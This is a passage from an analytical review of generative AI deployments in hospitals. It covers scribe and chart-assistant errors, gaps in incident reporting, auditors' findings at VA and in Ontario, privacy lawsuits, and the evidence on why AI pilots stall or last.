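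Clinicians at Duke caught Scout adding together doses that should have stayed separate when they evaluated its discharge-summary task, before anyone used that task in patient care. In an invented example, a steroid dose that steps down from 40 mg to 20 mg might appear as 60 mg. Yeh and colleagues report that no affected output entered a patient's chart.

The fix was an instruction to copy doses word for word. It was added first to the task under evaluation, then to the saved version of that task, and finally to Scout's general instructions, which apply to every user.

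Scout's developers found the retrieval failure themselves during testing in May. A crash during a search could have led Scout to answer without evidence, and their fix protected all users at once. They also built an error-reporting form into Scout because sorting informal reports had become too slow as use grew.

People whose job was to find faults made both discoveries, not clinicians checking answers during ordinary care. Duke also logs every run of a saved prompt, so if it discovers another defect, it can identify the users who may have received a wrong answer.

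### Why incident systems reveal so little

Hospitals usually learn about harm through incident reports, which staff file when something goes wrong or nearly does. Joyce and colleagues explain why AI errors are hard to find this way. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but most AI tools are invisible to them. Staff may also not realise that AI was involved, or may blame something else. Near misses are more common than harm and could reveal patterns earlier, but hospitals often fail to record them.

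If the woman's doctor notices the wrong lisinopril dose and corrects the draft, the doctor is unlikely to report the near miss, because correcting drafts is part of the job. If the doctor overlooks the wrong dose and the woman later faints from low blood pressure, a nurse might report a medication error without knowing where the dose came from.

The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest US health system, searched VA's incident system for any mention of AI and found none, according to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and its reporting form had no category for AI. VA's patient safety centre had requested one in 2025, but nobody had made a formal decision.

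The search found nothing, but this is not evidence of safety. VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write, and it had no measure of how widely staff used its chat tools in patient care. It therefore could not calculate a rate of harm, which requires the number of errors and the number of uses.

Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When an event is flagged, a clinical AI reviewer and the tool's two owners join the investigation, and they record cases that caused no harm. But the flag works only if someone suspects AI was involved. A permanent label on AI-drafted text in the record would also let investigators identify its role later.

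### What official auditors found

VA lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA inspector general first warned about them in a memo on 15 January and published the full review, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in June. Staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

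VA classified its ambient scribe as "high-impact", which required testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. VA did not require the same safeguards for its chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a medical record.

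The leaders were responding to federal policy that directed agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, which one leader interpreted as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". That may be sensible for drafting a meeting agenda, but for a clinical note the lowest level is the clinician reading the draft, and the messaging simulation suggests that the clinician's review is a weak safeguard on its own.

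The inspectors did not audit notes from the chat tools or identify an injured patient, so their evidence concerns missing safeguards. The VA agreed to two of their three recommendations and agreed in principle to the third. It plans to set rules for clinical use and track AI-related incidents by April 2027.

In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. During procurement, each scribe produced notes from the same two simulated visits. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and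 still win approval.

Will Falk, a consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. He is right that the results are a poor guide to current products, but he takes for granted that review works.

Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended making them do so. A confirmation box would clarify who was responsible but would do less for accuracy, since a hurried doctor can tick it without reading the note.

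### Lawsuits over recorded visits

In late November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. He alleges that a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his July appointment without his consent, and that he learned of it by reading his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent, according to de Marco (2025), *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*.

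Patients filed a similar suit against two other California systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court on 8 April 2026, according to TechTarget. In May, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) included the Sharp case and a second California state court case, Stewart v. Kurien, in a list of AI lawsuits. The list described allegations rather than court findings.

These suits are about privacy, so they don't show how often scribes cause medical harm. But the alleged false consent statements are relevant to human review, because a clinician who signs a note should know whether they asked the patient for permission. That makes this one of the easiest errors to catch. If the allegation is true, clinicians may have overlooked the statement because it was standard text. A hospital shouldn't treat an automatic statement like Stanford's as proof that the patient knew about the scribe or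 that the clinician reviewed the note.

### Do clinicians make fewer errors on their own?

Notes written without AI contain errors too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes missing data as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. Direct comparisons in outpatient care give mixed results:

| Measure | AI-generated notes | Clinicians' notes |
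|---|---|---|
| Notes with a hallucination, in a vendor's study | 31% | 20% |
| Accuracy, 18 pairs of notes (5 is best) | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| Thoroughness, same 18 pairs (5 is best) | 4.56 | 3.94 |

Fox and colleagues cite the vendor's study but doubt its standard because it found hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes. These hallucinations may be things doctors saw and wrote down but never said aloud. The 18 pairs come from *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient context*, where the gap in accuracy is tiny, equivalent to three points in total if each note received one rating.

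In a Veterans Health Administration study, 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes below those of 18 human note takers on five standardised cases, according to HealthDay (2026). But people writing notes for a study may take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic.

The case for AI is stronger in chart review, where people also miss a lot. Stanford's AI screen found far more of the surgical patients who qualified for a hospitalist's help than doctors had found in ordinary work. Some Scout users told Duke that the tool had found information they had missed in their own searches.

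For a hospital, the most useful comparison is between a reviewed AI draft and a document written without AI. The small Kyoto trial compared the two using simulated patients, and the edited drafts did better in most areas of quality.

Even if AI-generated notes and doctors' own notes had the same error rate, the AI-generated ones could be more dangerous. A colleague who reads a doctor's two-line note can see that it is incomplete and ask questions, but would have no reason to question an AI-generated note describing a full physical examination that never took place.

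## Implementers' accounts: why pilots stall and what lasting deployments share

Executives and consultants often repeat that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report on companies in general by the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab. According to Estrada (2025), the research drew on 150 interviews. About 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved a rapid rise in revenue, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

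Few hospital tools could meet the first standard, and some useful ones would also miss the second. AI scribes at UCSF brought in an estimated $3,044 more per physician a year, which is hardly a rapid rise. Stanford's hospice screen saves about 6,570 hours of work a year, but its financial effect was hard to quantify, so it could be counted as a failed pilot even while staff continued to rely on it.

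The claim has also changed in the retelling. Investors took it as a verdict on AI as a whole, though Fortune (2025) pointed out that this was not exactly what the research had found. Shah and colleagues cite it, by way of a Forbes article, to support the view that LLM pilots often fail when organisations don't invest in change management, real-world evaluation and help for users. By February 2026, the head of a health care AI company was writing of 95% of initiatives "never progressing beyond the pilot stage" and adding that health care was no exception (Dover, 2026, *Why Autonomous AI Is Failing and Hybrid Models Are Winning*). This differs from the original claim because a tool can get well past its pilot without raising profits.

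Health care has a similar statistic. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Closing the Gap Between AI Pilots and Payoff* (2026) advertises a report in which only 4% of health systems had scaled AI with measurable outcomes. The figure comes from a survey and interviews with more than 60 technology leaders, so 4% is probably two or three of them. The report appears to be *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) by Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals. Because the 4% is a share of health systems, it can't be converted into a failure rate for pilots.

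Results were less gloomy in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a broader, cross-industry survey in which 44% of respondents said AI was scaling across their enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. A company with one success and 19 abandoned pilots could give that answer, so the figure doesn't refute the 95% either, and nobody has a credible failure rate for hospital pilots.

Implementers' explanations are more useful than the percentage. The National Academy of Medicine sorts the barriers to adopting AI into four groups: reason, means, methods and desire to use. To adopt AI, a clinic needs a problem worth solving, the data and money to run the tool, a way to fit it into the work, and staff who want to use it.

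### Reason: the problem, the owner and the measure of success

Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says his organisation pursued ideas that sounded interesting before it had fully defined the problem. It now identifies the operational need first, which he says delays the start but brings results faster. In the experience of Ryan Smith of Intermountain Health in Utah, AI projects deliver the most when they have a clear sponsor, defined measures of success and early integration into daily work. Becker's Hospital Review reports both accounts in *AI regrets?*.

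Siddiqui's rule is sensible for a tool with a fixed task, but ChatEHR's chat window is a counterexample. Although Stanford interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff about their difficulties during the pilot, it launched a tool for open-ended questions, and users used it for hundreds of kinds of tasks. A health system that insisted on one defined problem might never have built it.

Each tool should have a named owner because someone has to notice faults and get them fixed. However, no published study appears to have compared how long tools last with and without one. Public accounts of large deployments don't allow that comparison either, because every deployment described in detail had a dedicated team.

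Leaders also draw opposite lessons from the same period. John Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital says urgency sometimes outpaced diligence there. Aaron Miri of Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida, wishes his system had been less cautious and moved faster where it had clear uses. Both may be right about their own organisation. But if either haste or caution can explain a disappointing result, an executive's hindsight is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

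Many health systems also start without deciding how they will judge success. A report by KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, found significant gaps in how health systems measure success, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026).

To measure a tool's effect, a hospital needs a control group as well as a baseline. In the UCLA trial, the control group also became faster without a scribe, so a hospital with only a baseline would have credited Nabla with nearly twice its real effect. Good measurement doesn't necessarily make a tool last, because it may give the finance department the evidence to cancel the contract.

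A tool can also become redundant when another product does the same job. Before signing a large contract, Boston Children's now compares a specialist vendor's product with general models it already has, such as OpenAI's. Brownstein says this has saved money and left the hospital with fewer systems to run. He gives no figures, but the reasoning is stronger than in most of these explanations because the hospital can test both products on the same task before it buys.

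### Means: data and money

John Gachago of Parrish Healthcare in Florida, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why digital health initiatives fail*, says many organisations invested early but underestimated the work needed to get their data, governance and workflows ready. He says pilots showed promise, but fragmented data, limited trust among clinicians and poor change management held back the results. His account covers predictive models, virtual assistants and automation in general, and it lists so many causes that it would be hard to disprove.

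A lack of infrastructure doesn't stop hospitals from launching AI tools. *63% of Health Systems Lack Advanced AI Strategy Frameworks* (Pennic, 2026) cites the KLAS report's finding that 93% of health systems deploy AI but under half have a dedicated data environment in which to test it. At least 43% therefore deploy AI without one, though these percentages don't show whether their tools stay in use for less time.

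Money is another common explanation for stalled pilots. Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud warns that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity could keep health systems from expanding AI beyond pilots (Hughes, 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*). Google sells cloud services and has an interest in how hospitals respond, but costs do fluctuate, as Duke's model costs for Scout did in 2026.

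Scout stayed in use after its expensive weeks, partly because Duke could change the software to make it cheaper. A hospital that rents a finished product has fewer options if its bill quadruples. Pilots can also make a project look cheaper than it will be later, since a vendor may discount the trial and enthusiastic staff may support it for free. Miri thinks hospitals can't fund AI on "hope" and that every project needs a defined return, in clinicians' time or in money. No study appears to have compared pilots with and without a budget for the following year.

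### Stanford's two early pilots

Two small pilots that Stanford ran between February and October 2024 come closest to a comparison on data. Each used a fixed prompt on a defined part of the record, and their results were very different.

| | Clinic pre-visit summaries | Nursing shift summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | A physician about to see a patient in an ear, nose and throat clinic | A nurse |
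| Content | Symptoms, medications, imaging results and reasons for referral | Key data charted during one shift |
| Source | One year of notes, such as consultations and procedures | Flowsheets, medications and measurements |
| Scale | 29 patients, three physicians, six weeks | Six nurses as reviewers |
| Usable | Two thirds | One eighth |

The obvious explanation for the gap is that notes already contain a clinician's interpretation. If a physician has written that a patient's hearing is getting worse, the model only has to find and repeat that sentence. A flowsheet, the grid in which nurses enter vital signs and other observations through the day, might show systolic blood pressures of 118, 112, 91 and 120. The model has to detect the dip, connect it with a dose given an hour earlier, and determine whether the next nurse needs to know.

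Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, even though Shah and colleagues don't give the number of nursing summaries. If there were only eight, one of them usable, and 19 of the 29 clinic summaries were usable, two equally good tools would produce a gap at least this wide in the clinic's favour about once in 90 tries.

The cause is much harder to establish because almost everything else differed too. Physicians judged the clinic summaries, which covered a year, and nurses judged the nursing summaries, which covered a few hours. The nurses may have had a stricter idea of "usable" for a document used to hand over responsibility for a patient. Stanford had also written the nursing prompt around an ideal note for patients with acute chest pain, which may have been too narrow or too demanding. Shah and colleagues say the nursing pilot needed significant refinement of the prompt and the context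 given to the model.

Stanford drew three lessons from the pilots: the software needs custom retrieval with real-time data, clinicians who know the task should refine the prompt in a close feedback loop, and the output should appear within existing workflows. These lessons are plausible, and Stanford's later automations followed them. But Stanford reports learning the first lesson from both projects, so that shared need can't by itself explain why one did five times as well as the other.

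The contrast therefore suggests only that success with one kind of summary is a poor guide to success with another, even in the same hospital with the same team. It can't show that flowsheets caused the failure, or that language models are unsuited to nurses' work. At Duke, nurses with access to Scout later ran more tasks per person than attending physicians did. A better test would have the model summarize the same patients and shifts once from the notes and once from the flowsheets, then have the same nurses rate both summaries without knowing which was which. It would also use a current model, since those from 2024 are well out of date.

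### Methods: workflow and training

The best evidence on workflow comes from tools that moved into the EHR. ChatEHR spared Stanford's staff the copying and pasting that their earlier chatbot required. At Duke, new Scout users were more likely to return the following month once the tool appeared inside the EHR in July. The system-wide launch was also in July, so reminders and conversations among colleagues may explain some of the increase.

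Clinicians who are given a tool may not use it or act on its output. Many clinicians at Vanderbilt never tried the scribe, although it ran in the EHR's own phone app. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers seldom fully followed GPT-4o's red alerts, although these appeared automatically.

Some technology leaders think poor integration is now a bigger obstacle than the AI itself. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Is ambient AI living up to its promise in healthcare?*, Darrell Bodnar of North Country Healthcare in New Hampshire says most AI scribes write good notes but struggle to support orders, referrals, billing and care plans reliably. He blames immature EHR integration, the available software connections and governance more than the AI's capability.

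Hyperscribe is a partial test of Bodnar's claim because it drafts orders and its maker also owns the EHR. Integration was largely solved, but almost all of the improvement in its test scores came from newer language models, so the AI's capability still mattered. Bodnar could be right about hospitals that buy their scribe and EHR from different companies.

Executives in these interviews rarely mention product quality, although some of the best evidence suggests that it matters. Duke's volunteers did better with one of the two scribes they tried. The accuracy of Stanford's screen of surgical patients depended heavily on the choice of model, and no sponsor or training programme could have fixed a version that missed three quarters of the patients it was meant to find. But these comparisons measured satisfaction, time and accuracy, and nobody followed the users for long enough to see which tools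 lasted.

Poor operating procedures can also make a deployment fail even when the tool works. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had to relaunch its service desk chatbot because the opt-out failed and people got poor service. Its chief information officer blamed the hospital's own processes.

Evidence on training is limited. Of 114 people who gave feedback on ChatEHR's training video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. Stanford also ran a help channel, built a library of prompts and held "prompt-a-thons", where staff wrote and tested questions together. Shah and colleagues found that two groups of users needed different help. Most users had little experience with generative AI, while those who knew consumer chatbots expected citations and more fluent conversation than ChatEHR offered.

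Stanford and Duke both required training for access, so they had no untrained users to compare and cannot show what the training achieved. At Vanderbilt, few people attended the online sessions, yet more than 1,200 clinicians used the scribe. Clinicians evidently did not need formal classes to try a scribe, which takes little more than a tap to start recording. A chart assistant may demand more skill, since users have to choose the right part of the record and phrase the question. A health system could test whether training helps by inviting a random half of its new users to a coaching session and comparing how many in each half still use the tool six months later.

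### Desire: trust and its limits

Clinicians who don't use a tool often give ordinary reasons, such as having a phone that doesn't work with Vanderbilt's AI scribe, rather than the distrust that appears in many lists of barriers. Those who give up on a scribe because its drafts are inaccurate do show a kind of distrust, but the remedy is a better product rather than a campaign to build confidence.

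A hospital that raised trust in its AI without improving the AI's accuracy might get higher use but also more errors in its records. In the simulation with faulty drafts, nearly all the doctors trusted the AI, and most of them missed each error.

Surveys of leaders add little on this point. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports that 75% of respondents considered it critically important to involve clinicians in designing and deploying AI. But every percentage in its main findings is a multiple of 12.5, as would happen in a survey of eight people. Involving clinicians probably helps. The staff who had worked with Scout's developers were among its first regular users, though they were also the people most likely to use it anyway.

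### Pilots that somebody was right to stop

A pilot is meant to inform a decision, so ending one can be a good result. A pilot has stalled if it drags on or lapses without anyone deciding its future. Stopping it is the right decision if justified by evidence about its safety, usefulness or cost, or by the arrival of a better alternative.

Health systems seldom publish their decisions to retire AI tools, but several executives described theirs in the Becker's Hospital Review article *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. Some of these tools may not have been generative AI.

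| Health system | Tool | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptist Health South Florida | Navigator that directed patients to the right kind of care | Dropped it | Fewer than 100 patients used it a month, and it usually sent them to too high a level of care |
| City of Hope, California | Commercial AI for improving clinical documentation | Stopped it and built its own | Information security and privacy |
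| FMOL Health, Louisiana | Billing tool meant to make coding easier | Ended the contract before launch | Installation was far more complex than promised |
| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots outside the EHR | Abandoned the approach | Unproven in real clinical work, or likely to duplicate Epic's plans |
| MUSC Health, South Carolina | A small vendor's tool for insurance denials | Chose Epic's version at the last moment | Epic's version came out sooner |

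Baptist's decision has the best evidence behind it, because in 90% of cases the navigator suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. If low use had been the only known problem, Baptist might have responded with a marketing campaign, and a successful one would have sent more patients to emergency departments unnecessarily. The other reasons are harder to judge from outside. A health system can also drop a product and still pursue the same use, as City of Hope did with an in-house replacement that it says succeeded.

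*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems were still dropping tools in 2026 because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant. The examples include Baptist's navigator and AI fall cameras at Renown, a Nevada system. A vendor's tool can become redundant even when it is implemented well.

John Muir Health in California made the opposite choice. Some of its pilots had run longer than planned because of unexpected results, poor adoption, disappointing outcomes or cost. It continued them because the vendors were improving the products in response to feedback. That could be wise while models are advancing so quickly, but the same argument would justify continuing almost any pilot. Setting a decision date and a minimum result in advance would keep a pilot from continuing indefinitely without good reason.

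Duke expects to stop many AI projects. Its chief health information officer, Eric Poon, told HealthLeaders that Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products, didn't demand "a mountain of evidence up front", and needed to "fail often and fail fast". Mass General Brigham is stricter about expanding a tool and first monitors its performance in real use, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*. The health system's chief technology officer, Nallan Sriraman, told Becker's that he didn't regret his decisions, including stopping pilots that had no governance.

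Under Poon's approach, a high failure rate may be a good sign. Suppose one health system tries 20 tools for six weeks each and keeps five, while another spends two years on a single tool and keeps it. The first system has a failure rate of 75% and the second has none, but the first ends up with five working tools instead of one. The approach is safe only if early users face little risk and someone stops the use of tools that fail.

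### Uses that leaders still refuse

Refusing a use of AI differs from stopping a product because a better product may not change the decision. In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems still named AI uses that they would not deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). Mass General Brigham and Reid Health already use AI elsewhere, so they are rejecting particular uses, not the technology as a whole.

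Opinion is less settled on AI that acts without a person checking it. In the small Becker's survey on autonomy, 62.5% of respondents named misinterpreted data as the main risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% relied on people to validate AI output. Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer at UCI Health in California, told Qventus that UCI was restructuring the governance it had built in 2023, which keeps a human in the loop, because future governance may not. A hospital's refusal of such AI in 2026 may therefore reflect current evidence and staff, and the hospital should record the reason so that it knows when to reconsider.

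### What the lasting deployments have in common

Stanford's and Duke's chart assistants and Vanderbilt's scribe all work with the EHR, and all had committed teams and support for users. Their rollouts differed, so neither a slow launch nor a sudden one can be essential. Vanderbilt gave its scribe to everyone on one day after a pilot, while Duke admitted users to its assistant, Scout, in small groups for ten months.

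Almost all published accounts cover only successful projects, so they cannot show whether the features those projects share are also common among failures. Suppose nine of ten lasting tools had an executive sponsor, and so did 36 of 40 that stalled. A study of the ten successes would list sponsorship as a key factor, even though the share is 90% in both groups and having a sponsor does not help predict whether a tool will last.

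Most of the available comparisons also measure adoption (the first uptake of a tool), when the relevant stage is sustainability (how long people keep using it). Researchers in implementation science, who study how proven practices become routine, treat the two separately (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026, *What is Implementation Science*). Reminders, for example, might increase adoption without improving sustainability. The ratings below are for sustainability unless otherwise stated.

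| Factor | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Product does the task well | Duke's randomised comparison of two scribes; tests of different models at Stanford and on Hyperscribe | Good for accuracy and satisfaction, untested for lasting use |
| Tool sits inside the EHR | More people returned to Scout after it moved into the EHR; ChatEHR removed copying and pasting | Moderate for early return, with other changes at the same time |
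| Access to the right data | Stanford's two early pilots | Weak, because the tasks, reviewers and prompts also differed |
| Training and support | Required at Stanford and Duke; Vanderbilt's scribe spread with few people in classes | Weak and mixed |
| Clinicians' trust | Leaders' accounts; doctors in a simulation trusted faulty drafts | No comparison, and too much trust is a risk |
| No overlap with another tool | Decisions at Mahaska and MUSC | Direct evidence that overlap ends some projects, but not how often |
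| Clearly defined problem | Reid Health's account, with ChatEHR's chat window as a counterexample | Opinion only |
| Named owner | Intermountain's account; advice from Joyce and colleagues | Opinion only |
| Budget after the pilot | Google Cloud's warning; Duke's changing costs | No comparison |
| Baseline and comparison group | The UCLA control group also became faster | Strong for measuring benefit, none for lasting use |
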